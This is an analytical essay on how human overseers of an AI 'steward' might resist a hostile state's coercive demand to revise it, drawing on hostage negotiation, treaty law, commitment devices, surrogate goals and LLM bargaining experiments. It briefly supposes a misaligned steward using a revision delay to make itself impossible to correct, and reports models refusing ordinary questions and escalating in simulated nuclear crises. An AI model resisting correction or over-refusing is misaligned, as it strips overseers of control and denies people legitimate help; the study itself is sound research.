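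In kidnappings, negotiators mostly lower the price. Colombian kidnappers who asked for as much as $100 million for a businessman settled for about $2 million on average. According to an insurer's figures, which Dolnik also quotes, 67% of kidnap victims came home after someone paid a ransom, 15% came home without one, and up to 10% died. Paying quickly is a mistake. In one case the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, treated the first payment as a fee for looking after the captive and then made another demand.

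Some hostage-takers have also studied the negotiators. Dolnik and Fitzgerald (2011), in *Negotiating hostage crises with the new terrorists*, describe large teams who are willing to die, can fight off a rescue and know the negotiators' "playbook" in detail. Dolnik, writing about the 2004 school siege in Beslan, Russia, adds that almost no trained negotiator has ever dealt with a terrorist hostage-taking. A state with AI advisers would know the playbook at least as well, and might recognize that a bank holiday was an excuse for delay.

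It also matters whether the overseers could grant part of what the state wants. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (Zartman, 2003) contrasts attackers who pursue an unattainable dream, such as world revolution, with others whose aims are finite and can be divided or exchanged. The overseers could inspect fewer sites, or the same sites less often, but they could hardly satisfy a state that objects to the steward's existence by dissolving part of it.

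Dolnik advises governments to keep a "flexible response" and judge each incident separately. He argues that ruling out substantial concessions in advance would prevent a successful end to the great majority of kidnappings. A no-concessions policy does allow talking, so the overseers could use most of these techniques without abandoning it. They would have to abandon it only if the techniques failed and only a real concession might still save the city.

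### The missiles in Turkey

President Kennedy made a concession of this kind during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, implied in a letter that an American promise not to invade Cuba would be enough. A second letter the next morning also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That day an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed. Kennedy formally accepted the terms of the first letter and sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to grant the demand about Turkey in private.

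The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, described the meeting in a cable to Moscow, since published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. According to the cable, Robert Kennedy said that bombing the Cuban bases would lead to a war in which millions of Americans and Russians would die. Kennedy offered to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in four or five months, but said that the president could not announce this publicly because it would "seriously tear apart NATO". He wanted an answer the next day and called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". In a commentary that the archive reprints, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argue that this approach succeeded where coercion alone might have failed, because it gave Khrushchev something to gain from withdrawing and made the withdrawal less humiliating.

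In the terms used above, H was in the millions and L was small. Khrushchev later called the pledge "symbolic" because the Jupiters were already obsolete. The US Air Force dismantled them in April 1963, and Polaris submarines, which were much harder to attack, took over their role in the Mediterranean (National Security Archive, 2023). The concession still had drawbacks. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that Turkey's defence minister warned that removing the missiles would hurt confidence in the United States. The Americans reversed planned cuts in military aid to win over the Turkish generals, and they also removed the Jupiters in Italy so that the Turkish withdrawal would attract less attention.

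Kennedy also managed to hide the precedent. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* recounts the official story, that the Soviet Union withdrew in return for a vague promise not to invade Cuba. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that he and the others who knew of the deal had denied it in every forum. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's diary of the crisis for publication, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to it. By then historians had pieced much of the deal together, and a former Turkish president had told his country's parliament about it in 1970. But the secret held through the years when it could have hurt Kennedy most. The overseers might also be able to hide a side concession, such as moving some equipment away from a border, though they could not hide a rule change.

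The settlement gives weaker support for conceding to the state in the 72-hour case. Both sides had made threats, and Kennedy got what he had demanded, the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. The historian Philip Nash calls the exchange the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War. The state in the 72-hour case offers only not to detonate its weapons, and it would keep them. In a deal like the Cuban one, the overseers would relax the inspection rule and the state would give up its weapons.

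### Taking a coerced revision back

Conceding looks much better if the overseers can undo the revision once the danger has passed, and international law seems to allow this. Article 51 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, gives no legal effect to a state's consent if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative personally. Article 52 voids a treaty if a state procured it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

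Threatening to kill the overseers would fall under the first rule, and threatening a city would fall under the second. The first is much older. *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a legal commentary on Article 51, explains that until the end of the Second World War most lawyers thought coercing the negotiator made a treaty void, but coercing the whole country did not. It quotes the jurist Bluntschli on troops who surrounded a Polish assembly and threatened the voters with death or prison until they ratified a treaty. He considered the treaty void because the voters were not free. Overseers who live in the threatened city would be in much the same position as those voters.

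On paper, the convention favors the victim. Article 44 does not allow a coerced treaty to be voided only in part, so the coercing state cannot keep the parts it likes. Under Article 45, a state that goes along with a treaty for long enough can lose its right to object on some grounds, such as fraud, but coercion is not one of them. Article 69 lets the victim demand a return, "as far as possible", to the position that would have existed otherwise, and denies the coercing state the same right. These rules apply only to treaties between states, so if the revision took another form, the overseers would have to write a similar rule into the steward's founding documents.

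Enforcing the rules is harder. A state seeking to escape a coerced treaty must normally give three months' notice. If the other side objects, the two sides have twelve months to settle the matter, after which either can ask for a conciliation commission. The commission has another twelve months to report, and its report is not binding. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 827th meeting* (1966), from the UN body that drafted the convention, records a complaint that there was no impartial machinery to decide what counted as coercion. Overseers who could vote to restore the inspection rule would avoid this delay, but the state would still have to let the inspectors in. If the overseers had a reliable right to reverse concessions, the state might also demand something they could not take back.

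Suspending the rule may be a better compromise than deleting it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) similarly favored suspending a treaty that a state could no longer carry out, rather than ending it, unless the obstacle was clearly permanent. Article 72 of the finished convention adds that the parties must not do anything during a suspension that would obstruct the treaty's return. The overseers could suspend inspections for ninety days on condition that the state neither built nor moved any weapons. If this led to 2,000 deaths instead of 20,000, conceding would have to attract more than fifty times as many threats before refusing became the better policy. However, suspending inspections would remove the people who would normally check whether the state was keeping to the condition.

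A concession cannot be reversed if it dissolves the steward. Article 61 covers the destruction of something a treaty depends on, and one of the commission's examples is a dam. A state that destroyed the dam by breaking its obligations cannot use the loss as an excuse to abandon the treaty, but the dam is still gone. The overseers could likewise declare the steward's dissolution void, but no steward would remain with the authority to act on the declaration.

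A revision that shifts military power is just as hard to undo, even if the overseers can restore the old text in an afternoon. Removing the Jupiters was fairly safe because the submarines replaced them. Suppose instead that the state uses a year without inspections to go from threatening one city to threatening ten. When the overseers restore the rule, the state turns the inspectors away and makes a new demand, with 10,000,000 lives at stake. If q is still 0.1, refusing now means 1,000,000 expected deaths. Overseers who decide case by case should then accept any demand that would do less harm than that, including demands they would have been right to refuse a year earlier. A fair estimate of L for the first concession would have included these later losses, but overseers with only a few hours left might not have thought of them.

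## Binding the overseers so that they cannot concede quickly

Overseers can easily promise to refuse demands while nobody is threatening them, but a state may expect them to break that promise once lives are at stake. The founders of the arrangement could therefore make concessions slow or impossible, so that a threat would fail even if the overseers wanted to give in.

### When a pledge to refuse is believable

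The economists Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe how their model runs:

1. The government decides how much to spend on protection. The more it spends, the likelier a hostage-taking is to fail before anyone has been captured.
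2. The terrorists estimate their chance of capturing hostages and the chance that the government would then give in. They attack if they expect to gain.
3. If they succeed, the government learns who the hostages are and decides whether to concede.

The game can therefore end with no attack, a failed attack, a concession or a refusal.

The same steps fit a state that is thinking of hiding weapons in order to threaten the overseers. A threat was worth aG − (1 − a)K to the state, where *a* is the chance of a concession, G the gain from one and K the loss from a refusal. Let f be the chance that inspectors find the weapons before the state can make its demand, and D what the state loses if they do. The whole plan is then worth

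(1 − f)[aG − (1 − a)K] − fD.

If G is 10, K is 1, D is 5 and the state estimates *a* at 0.5, it expects to gain from the plan as long as f is below about 0.47. If the state is certain that the overseers will refuse, *a* is zero and it expects to lose whatever the inspectors do. A credible pledge to refuse can therefore make up for poor inspections.

The problem is the third step. A government pledges to refuse before it knows whom the terrorists will capture, and if the hostages are important enough, it will regret the pledge. Economists call such a policy *time-inconsistent*, because the government has good reason to adopt it and later good reason to drop it. In the earlier example, the overseers expected 100,000 deaths from refusing and 20,000 from conceding. They would keep their pledge only if breaking it meant losing something they valued more than the 80,000 lives they expected to save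 by conceding.

Lapan and Sandler consider whether a government's reputation could be that extra penalty for conceding when incidents are repeated. It might be enough when the hostages are a few travellers, but a hostile state can choose how many people to threaten. If the overseers value their reputation at 50,000 lives, they will refuse any threat with an expected toll below 70,000 and concede to any threat above it, so the state will threaten a capital instead of a town.

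In Sandler and Arce's model, a pledge not to concede works only if the terrorists believe it, both sides have full information, the terrorists gain nothing except from concessions, and protection is good enough to make attacks fail. They doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. A fanatical group, for example, may attack for publicity or martyrdom even if it expects a refusal. They think that stopping a government from breaking its pledge requires something stronger, such as a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment.

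### Pledges that governments broke

In June 1985 members of the Lebanese group Hizballah hijacked an American airliner, TWA flight 847. They killed a US Navy diver, held 39 men for up to 17 days and demanded that Israel free 766 Lebanese prisoners. President Reagan declared that America would never make concessions to terrorists. Gilbert (2019) recounts in *‘No Concessions’?* that Israel released a little under half of the prisoners three days after the Americans came home, and that officials of both countries denied any connection. In 1985 and 1986 Reagan's administration also traded arms for three other American hostages in the Iran-Contra affair.

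Israel had the same policy of refusing to negotiate, but Sandler and Arce note that its government was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren Palestinian gunmen seized at Maalot in May 1974.

Gilbert finds that the American policy has shrunk to a much narrower rule against giving the government's own money to a designated terrorist organization to free a civilian. The United States traded five Taliban prisoners for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, in 2014. The FBI reportedly helped one hostage's family pay al-Qaeda through a Pakistani middleman. The United States also tends to negotiate when the hostage-taker is a state. Iran freed the journalist Jason Rezaian as part of a larger deal in which the United States released several Iranian prisoners and agreed to pay $1.7 billion it owed from the days of the Shah.

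These cases show that governments have broken such pledges to save a handful of people, or even one. A state that threatened a million people would have some reason to expect the overseers to do the same. The cases don't show how often governments break these pledges, because a quiet refusal attracts less attention than a scandal.

### Delays, ratification and automatic invalidity

The simplest way to bind the overseers is a mandatory delay. Suppose a revision can take effect only after the overseers have voted for it twice, six months apart, and the same delay applies to any change in the delay itself. If a state then demanded that they delete the inspection rule within 72 hours, they could not comply.

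The state can extend its deadline, but it must then keep its weapons hidden for six months from inspectors who know which country to search. The table gives the value of the threat to the state if inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the weapons each month, G is 10, D is 5, and the overseers are certain to concede eventually.

| Delay | Chance that the weapons stay hidden | Value of the threat to the state |
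|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 0.28 | −0.8 |

A year's delay would thus deter this state from threatening even overseers who always give in. But if the inspectors' monthly chance of success is only 1%, the threat is still worth about 8.3 after a year. In the 72-hour case they have already failed for years, although they did not know then where to look. A delay would also give people time to leave the threatened city, so the state could kill fewer of them.

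The state could respond by demanding only the first vote within 72 hours. The overseers could vote to concede and then reverse themselves at the second vote, so the state would have to keep up its threat in between. A state can easily do that with sabotage but would struggle to keep an army on alert, so delays protect the overseers much better against threats of war.

Requiring ratification in several countries increases the number of people the state has to frighten. If five legislatures must all approve a revision and each would do so under threat with probability 0.9, the chance that all five approve is about 0.59. With ten legislatures it is 0.35. Requiring ten would deter a state that loses as much from a refusal as it gains from a concession, since it needs a chance of success above 0.5. It would not deter an anonymous bluffer, who needs only about 0.09. These figures hold only if the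 legislatures decide independently, and one frightening broadcast could sway all of them. Legislators whose own cities are safe may find it easier to refuse, though.

Schelling points out in his essay on bargaining that if a law limits what the president's negotiators can offer, and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it, the negotiators have a firm position that everyone can see. The overseers could likewise point to parliaments that are not due to sit for months.

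A third kind of lock would make any revision void if the overseers adopted it under threat. The treaty rules on coercion let a victim escape afterwards, whereas this rule would prevent the revision from ever taking effect. The state would know that G was zero even if every overseer voted for the revision it demanded. But somebody has to decide whether there was a threat. The steward could use that power to veto its overseers, and if a court decided instead, the state could threaten the judges. A more mechanical rule would suspend all revisions for a fixed period after any public threat, but a state could avoid this by making its threat in private.

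A state can check any of these locks, which it cannot do with a pledge. It can read the rules, and it may be able to inspect the code if the founders build the delay into the steward's software. The state may still decide to detonate its weapons, and the overseers could not then save the city by conceding. People who think the overseers should be free to concede will object to locks for that reason.

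### Constitutions, ransoms and bus fares

Constitutions offer the closest precedent. On 10 July 1940, with German troops occupying much of France, the French parliament voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Pétain the power to write a new constitution. The constitution of 1946 barred any revision while foreign forces occupied French metropolitan territory. Article 89 of the 1958 constitution is broader and forbids beginning or continuing a revision while the integrity of the territory is in jeopardy. Belgium forbids revisions in wartime or when its parliament cannot meet freely, and Spain forbids initiating one in wartime or during a state of emergency.

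These bans would cover an invasion more clearly than a threat. A state that has only announced that it has hidden weapons hasn't occupied anything, so the steward's founders would have to write a broader trigger. A constitution also can't stop an occupier from ignoring it. The steward might do better here, because its founders could design it to be unable to accept a revision early, whatever anyone orders.

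American bus companies used a physical lock of this kind. In the 1960s, robbers often targeted drivers, who carried cash to make change. Companies began to require the exact fare, which passengers dropped into a box that the driver could not open. Robberies of drivers fell sharply, but in New York some robbers appear to have turned to the subway. Sandler and Arce report that terrorists similarly switched from hijackings to kidnappings as soon as airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. A state that could get nothing from the overseers might likewise threaten the engineers who maintain the steward, or demand money or territory from an ordinary government.

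Italy tried to apply the bus companies' approach to the families of kidnapping victims. Under a 1991 law, prosecutors must freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and of close relatives, so that the family cannot raise a ransom. The law also bans ransom insurance, though a magistrate can approve a payment that would help catch the kidnappers. Kidnappings in Italy had already fallen far from their late-1970s peak before the law existed, so it cannot explain the whole decline. Gilbert describes such measures as locking a family's assets if the family reports the kidnapping, which gives relatives who know this a reason not to report it. Overseers under a similar rule would have a reason to hide a threat and present the revision as their own idea.

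Colombia went further with Law 40 of 1993, which made it a crime to help pay a ransom. Faure lists Colombia among the countries that outlawed any contact with hostage-takers. Later in 1993, Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law, reasoning that the state could not punish people for paying to save a life.

Punishing overseers for conceding does not make it impossible for them to concede. A parent may accept prison to get a child back, and an overseer might accept it to save a city. Courts and prosecutors also sympathize with people in that position. American law forbids giving money to designated terrorist organizations, and Gilbert reports that a White House official threatened the parents of James Foley, a journalist whom Islamic State held and later killed, with prosecution. But she adds that nobody in the United States has ever been prosecuted for paying a ransom.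 A hostile state that knew this would give the penalty little weight.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the American government used threats to demand that Anthropic, an American company, loosen the limits on its Claude models. The government already used Claude on its classified networks, and Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human.

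The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of Claude. According to NPR's *Deadline looms as Anthropic rejects Pentagon demands it remove AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February, and the company had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to agree. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force the company to drop its limits. He refused despite these threats, and called the last two contradictory because one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential.

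Amodei argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance threatens basic liberties. Pentagon officials told NPR that they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a contractor should not decide how the military uses a lawful product. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that American soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", which cast Anthropic as the side using its position to coerce.

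On the Friday, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he formally made in March under two separate laws. Anthropic sued over both.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation and blocked the wider ban. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Lin's finding that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

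On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law behind it doesn't require a hostile motive, and that it was reasonable to fear that a heavily restricted model might fail during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also concluded that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views.

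On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected a rehearing. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

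Whether this was extortion depends on the threat. Ending the contract was ordinary bargaining, because a customer may stop buying. The designation was extortion if the government only wanted to punish a refusal, as Lin's finding suggests. It was closer to a warning if the government considered a restricted model dangerous, a view the appeals court thought reasonable. The two courts read the same facts differently, and overseers with three days to decide could hardly expect to judge a state's motives more reliably.

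The dispute is only a partial guide to the overseers' position. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and to courts, and it threatened a company's business, whereas a hostile state might threaten a city. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the government's side, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the public and that a supplier who can withhold technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A hostile state could not claim that kind of authority over the overseers. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal within hours. The overseers would have no rival who could change the steward for the hostile state.

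Amodei could have reversed Anthropic's refusal at any time before the deadline, so pressing him might have worked. If the company had been unable to lift the limits, the Pentagon would have had less reason to threaten it. But the Pentagon might also have had more reason to stop using Claude, because nobody could have lifted the limits in an emergency, which is what the appeals court's majority worried about.

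### When the steward really is faulty

The overseers exist to correct the steward, and a lock that delays a coerced revision also delays a necessary one. Suppose that a fault in the way the steward distributes medicine kills 5,000 people a month, and that faults this bad appear once in twenty years. A six-month delay then causes 30,000 deaths per fault, or 75,000 over fifty years. If each coerced concession would cause 20,000 deaths, as before, the delay has to prevent at least four concessions in those fifty years to save more lives than it loses. If one state threatens a city despite the lock and the overseers cannot concede, another 100,000 people die on average, and the delay has to prevent at least nine concessions.

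These figures are invented, and they leave out the worst possibility, which is that a steward whose goals had gone wrong might spend the six months making itself impossible to revise. The founders could confidently adopt a long delay only if they already trusted the steward's goals, and in that case they would have less need of overseers.

Locks can also block changes unrelated to any threat. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments during a federal intervention in one of its states. In February 2018 President Michel Temer put an army general in charge of security in Rio de Janeiro, which counted as an intervention. Congress could not pass amendments for the rest of the year, and Temer shelved a pension reform he had been struggling to find votes for.

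The locks that make it harder to force a change also make it easier for a hostile state to prevent one. Suppose the state benefits from a fault in the steward that the overseers are about to repair. If ten countries must ratify the repair, the state has to frighten only one of them into voting no. If threats make revisions void, the state can block the repair by publicly threatening war unless the overseers carry it out.

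For emergencies, the founders could let the overseers suspend any of the steward's functions at once and keep the delay for permanent changes. This would stop the deaths from the medicine fault, but the state in the 72-hour case would then demand that the overseers suspend inspections instead. Alternatively, a panel of engineers could have the power to lift the delay once they had confirmed a fault. The state would then threaten the engineers. Choosing them by lot and keeping their names secret would make that harder, but the public could not hold them to account for their decision.

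## Policies between refusing and conceding

If a lock prevents the overseers from conceding, they may lose a city, but being free to concede invites more threats. Researchers who study how AI systems might bargain with each other have proposed policies meant to avoid both outcomes. One is to concede just rarely enough that making threats isn't worthwhile for a state. The others are meant to ensure that a threat does little harm even if the state carries it out.

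### Conceding at random

If the state would gain 10 from a concession (G) and lose 10 from a refusal (K), a threat is worth making only when the chance of a concession is above K/(G + K), which here is one half. If overseers concede 45% of the time, the threat's expected value is 4.5 − 5.5 = −1, so the state should not make it, just as it would not if they always refused. If the state makes the threat anyway, the overseers still have a 45% chance of ending the crisis by conceding.

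Mikhail Samin, in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, takes the general rule from a web novel by Yudkowsky. Two people have $10 to divide. One proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A person who is offered $4 and considers $5 fair should accept slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then averages just under the $5 he would have got from a fair split, and the other person still usually gets $4. Samin applies the same rule to Chicken. Suppose a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, 2 from a fair arrangement and −100 from a crash. If he commits to driving straight, the other driver can swerve about 97% of the time and still leave him worse off on average than the fair arrangement would.

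The rule also discourages large demands. Overseers who decide case by case give a state reason to ask for more, but under a random policy a state that asks for more is less likely to get it. If K is 10 and the state would gain 30 instead of 10, the overseers must concede less than a quarter of the time.

The table shows how much the policy would save once a threat arrives. It uses the earlier figures, in which refusing leads to 100,000 expected deaths and conceding to 20,000, and keeps G at 10.

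| What a refusal costs the state (K) | The overseers concede just under | Expected deaths per threat |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 28,000 |
| 10 | 50% | 60,000 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 92,700 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99,200 |

The policy achieves most of what conceding would achieve against a state that would lose heavily from a refusal, and it still discourages the threat. It is barely different from refusing when the state is bluffing. But the overseers have to know which kind of state they face. If they assume that K is 10 and concede 45% of the time, a bluffer whose K is 1 gains an average of 4.5 − 0.55 = 3.95 from each threat. Samin advises anyone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse. In the 72-hour case, where the weapons may not exist, that would mean conceding at most 9% of the time.

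The overseers could do better by conceding at the higher rate only to a state that has proved it has the weapons. The proof might also raise K, because it could help the steward find the arsenal. But a state with real weapons is more likely to carry out its threat. If it were certain to do so, overseers who refused 55% of the time would lose the city 55% of the time.

A state might also come back with a smaller demand after a refusal. When a commenter on Samin's essay asks about this, Samin shows how it can go wrong. If someone proposes to keep $9 of the $10, gets his way half the time and otherwise settles for an even split, he averages $7. The overseers would therefore have to find out the least the state would accept, draw once, and refuse every later version of the demand.

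They would also have to abide by the draw. If the result is to refuse, they would still expect to save 80,000 lives by conceding, so they need a lock as much as overseers who have promised always to refuse. They would also have to defend the lottery in public, and another commenter wonders how anyone could announce such a policy without being accused of "gambling with lives". One reply suggests being unpredictable instead of truly random, as nuclear powers sometimes are. However, a state cannot check the odds of an unpredictable committee, especially one that faces a single nuclear threat in a generation. The steward could instead run a draw that outsiders can verify.

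One critic in the same discussion points out that even a verified draw may not deter a state that has already committed to making the threat whatever the odds.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that people give an agent so that anyone threatening it will target something harmless instead of what those people value. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) named the idea and illustrated it with an example. Alice wants to stay alive, and Bob extorts money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob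 can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

In the 72-hour case, the substitute might be a nuclear explosion in an evacuated desert. The overseers would commit to treating a threat against the desert as seriously as a threat against a city. If they would concede to the city threat 45% of the time, they would also concede to the desert threat 45% of the time. The state would have the same chance of getting the inspection rule deleted, but if the overseers refused and the state carried out its threat, the bomb would hit only empty desert.

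This means the overseers would sometimes have to give up the rule to prevent an explosion that would hurt nobody. If they never did, the state would go back to threatening the city. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't reduce concessions, and the 20,000 deaths the overseers expect from losing the rule would still follow.

Carrying out the substitute threat must also harm the state as much as carrying out the original would. Suppose the state would lose 10 by destroying a city, mostly through retaliation, but only 2 by exploding a weapon in the desert. If the overseers concede 45% of the time, threatening the city is worth 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 to the state, and threatening the desert is worth 4.5 − 1.1 = 3.4. The surrogate goal would then lead the state to make a threat it would not otherwise have made. If the state would lose more from the desert explosion than from destroying the city, a state determined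 to make a threat would choose the city. To keep the losses equal, the overseers would have to punish an explosion in an empty desert as severely as a million deaths, which no electorate seems likely to support.

Calculating the right punishment requires knowing what the state gives up to make each threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information among the main obstacles. Baumann also warns against deliberately making the surrogate goal unattractive, since threateners might then punish people for adopting surrogate goals by targeting the original goal.

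Even if the desert were as easy to threaten as a city, the state would have no reason to prefer it. The overseers could give it one by conceding slightly less often when it threatens a city, say 40% of the time instead of 45%. The state could also threaten both targets at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that can grow, so that Bob makes a larger sphere when he wants to make a larger threat. The overseers could similarly care more about three desert explosions than about one.

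A surrogate goal works only if the state believes the AI has it. If Bob thinks Alice is pretending to care about the sphere, he will threaten her life as before, though Baumann notes that she is then no worse off than if she had changed nothing. Baumann expects AI systems to convince a threatener more easily than people can, because designers can build in the surrogate goal from the start and a threatener might be able to simulate the system to check. People cannot easily decide to care about platinum. The nearest human example he offers, with some doubt, is many people's strong reaction to the burning of flags or holy books.

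The human overseers vote on revisions. They could let the steward decide how to answer threats, but it would then be deciding whether to accept a coerced change to itself. They could instead adopt a rule that binds their own votes, but they would be tempted to repeal it as soon as a state threatened the desert. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection about AI systems. An agent that has come to care about platinum spheres has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that it can no longer be threatened through it. Baumann thinks that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, and that this problem can be solved. The overseers would need another lock to keep themselves from repealing their rule.

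### How language models answer threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money on spreading rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They compared four methods:

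- A prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, so that the model answers both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat and then rewrites it as the ordinary threat. In a fresh conversation, it answers the rewritten version without knowing about the original.
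- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

They sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured the squared difference between the model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one. A score of zero is a perfect match, and 0.001 would mean a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning scored best, the three-step procedure was slightly worse, and the simple prompt was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left the models' answers to ordinary threats essentially unchanged.

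The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, a model could prevent money from burning, but nobody had made a threat. The procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and a little over 5% for the simple prompt when the models reasoned step by step. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often.

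Oesterheld and colleagues separated the steps partly because a model that knows nobody will be hurt might be less willing to give in. The overseers would have the same difficulty. They could copy the procedure by having one group translate a threat against a desert into a threat against a city and another group vote on the translated version, but the voters couldn't know about the real threat, which would be hard to arrange once it was in the news.

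The results show that a model can learn to give matching answers, at least when its only choices are to give in or not. The experiments had no threatener who could choose what to threaten, so they do not show that one would choose the harmless version. The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The team had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many of the rewriting tasks that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 scenarios.

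In early trials, before anyone gave the models a surrogate goal, some seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team rewrote its instructions to the models to get more varied and sensible answers.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* found that newer models were much more consistently stubborn. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises. They could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever chose one, even when losing. The mildest option they chose was returning to their starting position, which made up 6.9% of their actions. When one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, or 18% if the move involved using tactical nuclear weapons or worse.

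GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest move in each game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne's models were playing rivals in a contest that one of them would win, whereas the overseers would be answering a demand. With that caveat, his results suggest that overseers who took advice from such models might hear only arguments for refusing. A hostile state that took such models' advice might escalate when its deadline expired. A random policy would be especially dangerous against such a state, since it depends on the state not making threats that wouldn't benefit it.

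### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of arrangements that let both sides keep their bargaining positions while making conflict less destructive. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Telling whether a change is one usually requires predicting what would have happened without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which option is better for them depends on how they would have played, and that may be impossible to know.

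A *safe Pareto improvement* doesn't require the prediction, because it leaves everyone at least as well off no matter how they would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea for people who have representatives play a game for them and can agree beforehand on the representatives' instructions.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. In this version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself nothing. He would never concede, because swerving is always better for him. Before they drive, the two agree to play on paper instead. Each writes "dare" or "swerve", they reveal their choices at the same time, and they then do whatever they agreed for that result.

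| Choices | Payoffs on the road (first driver, second driver) | Payoffs on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

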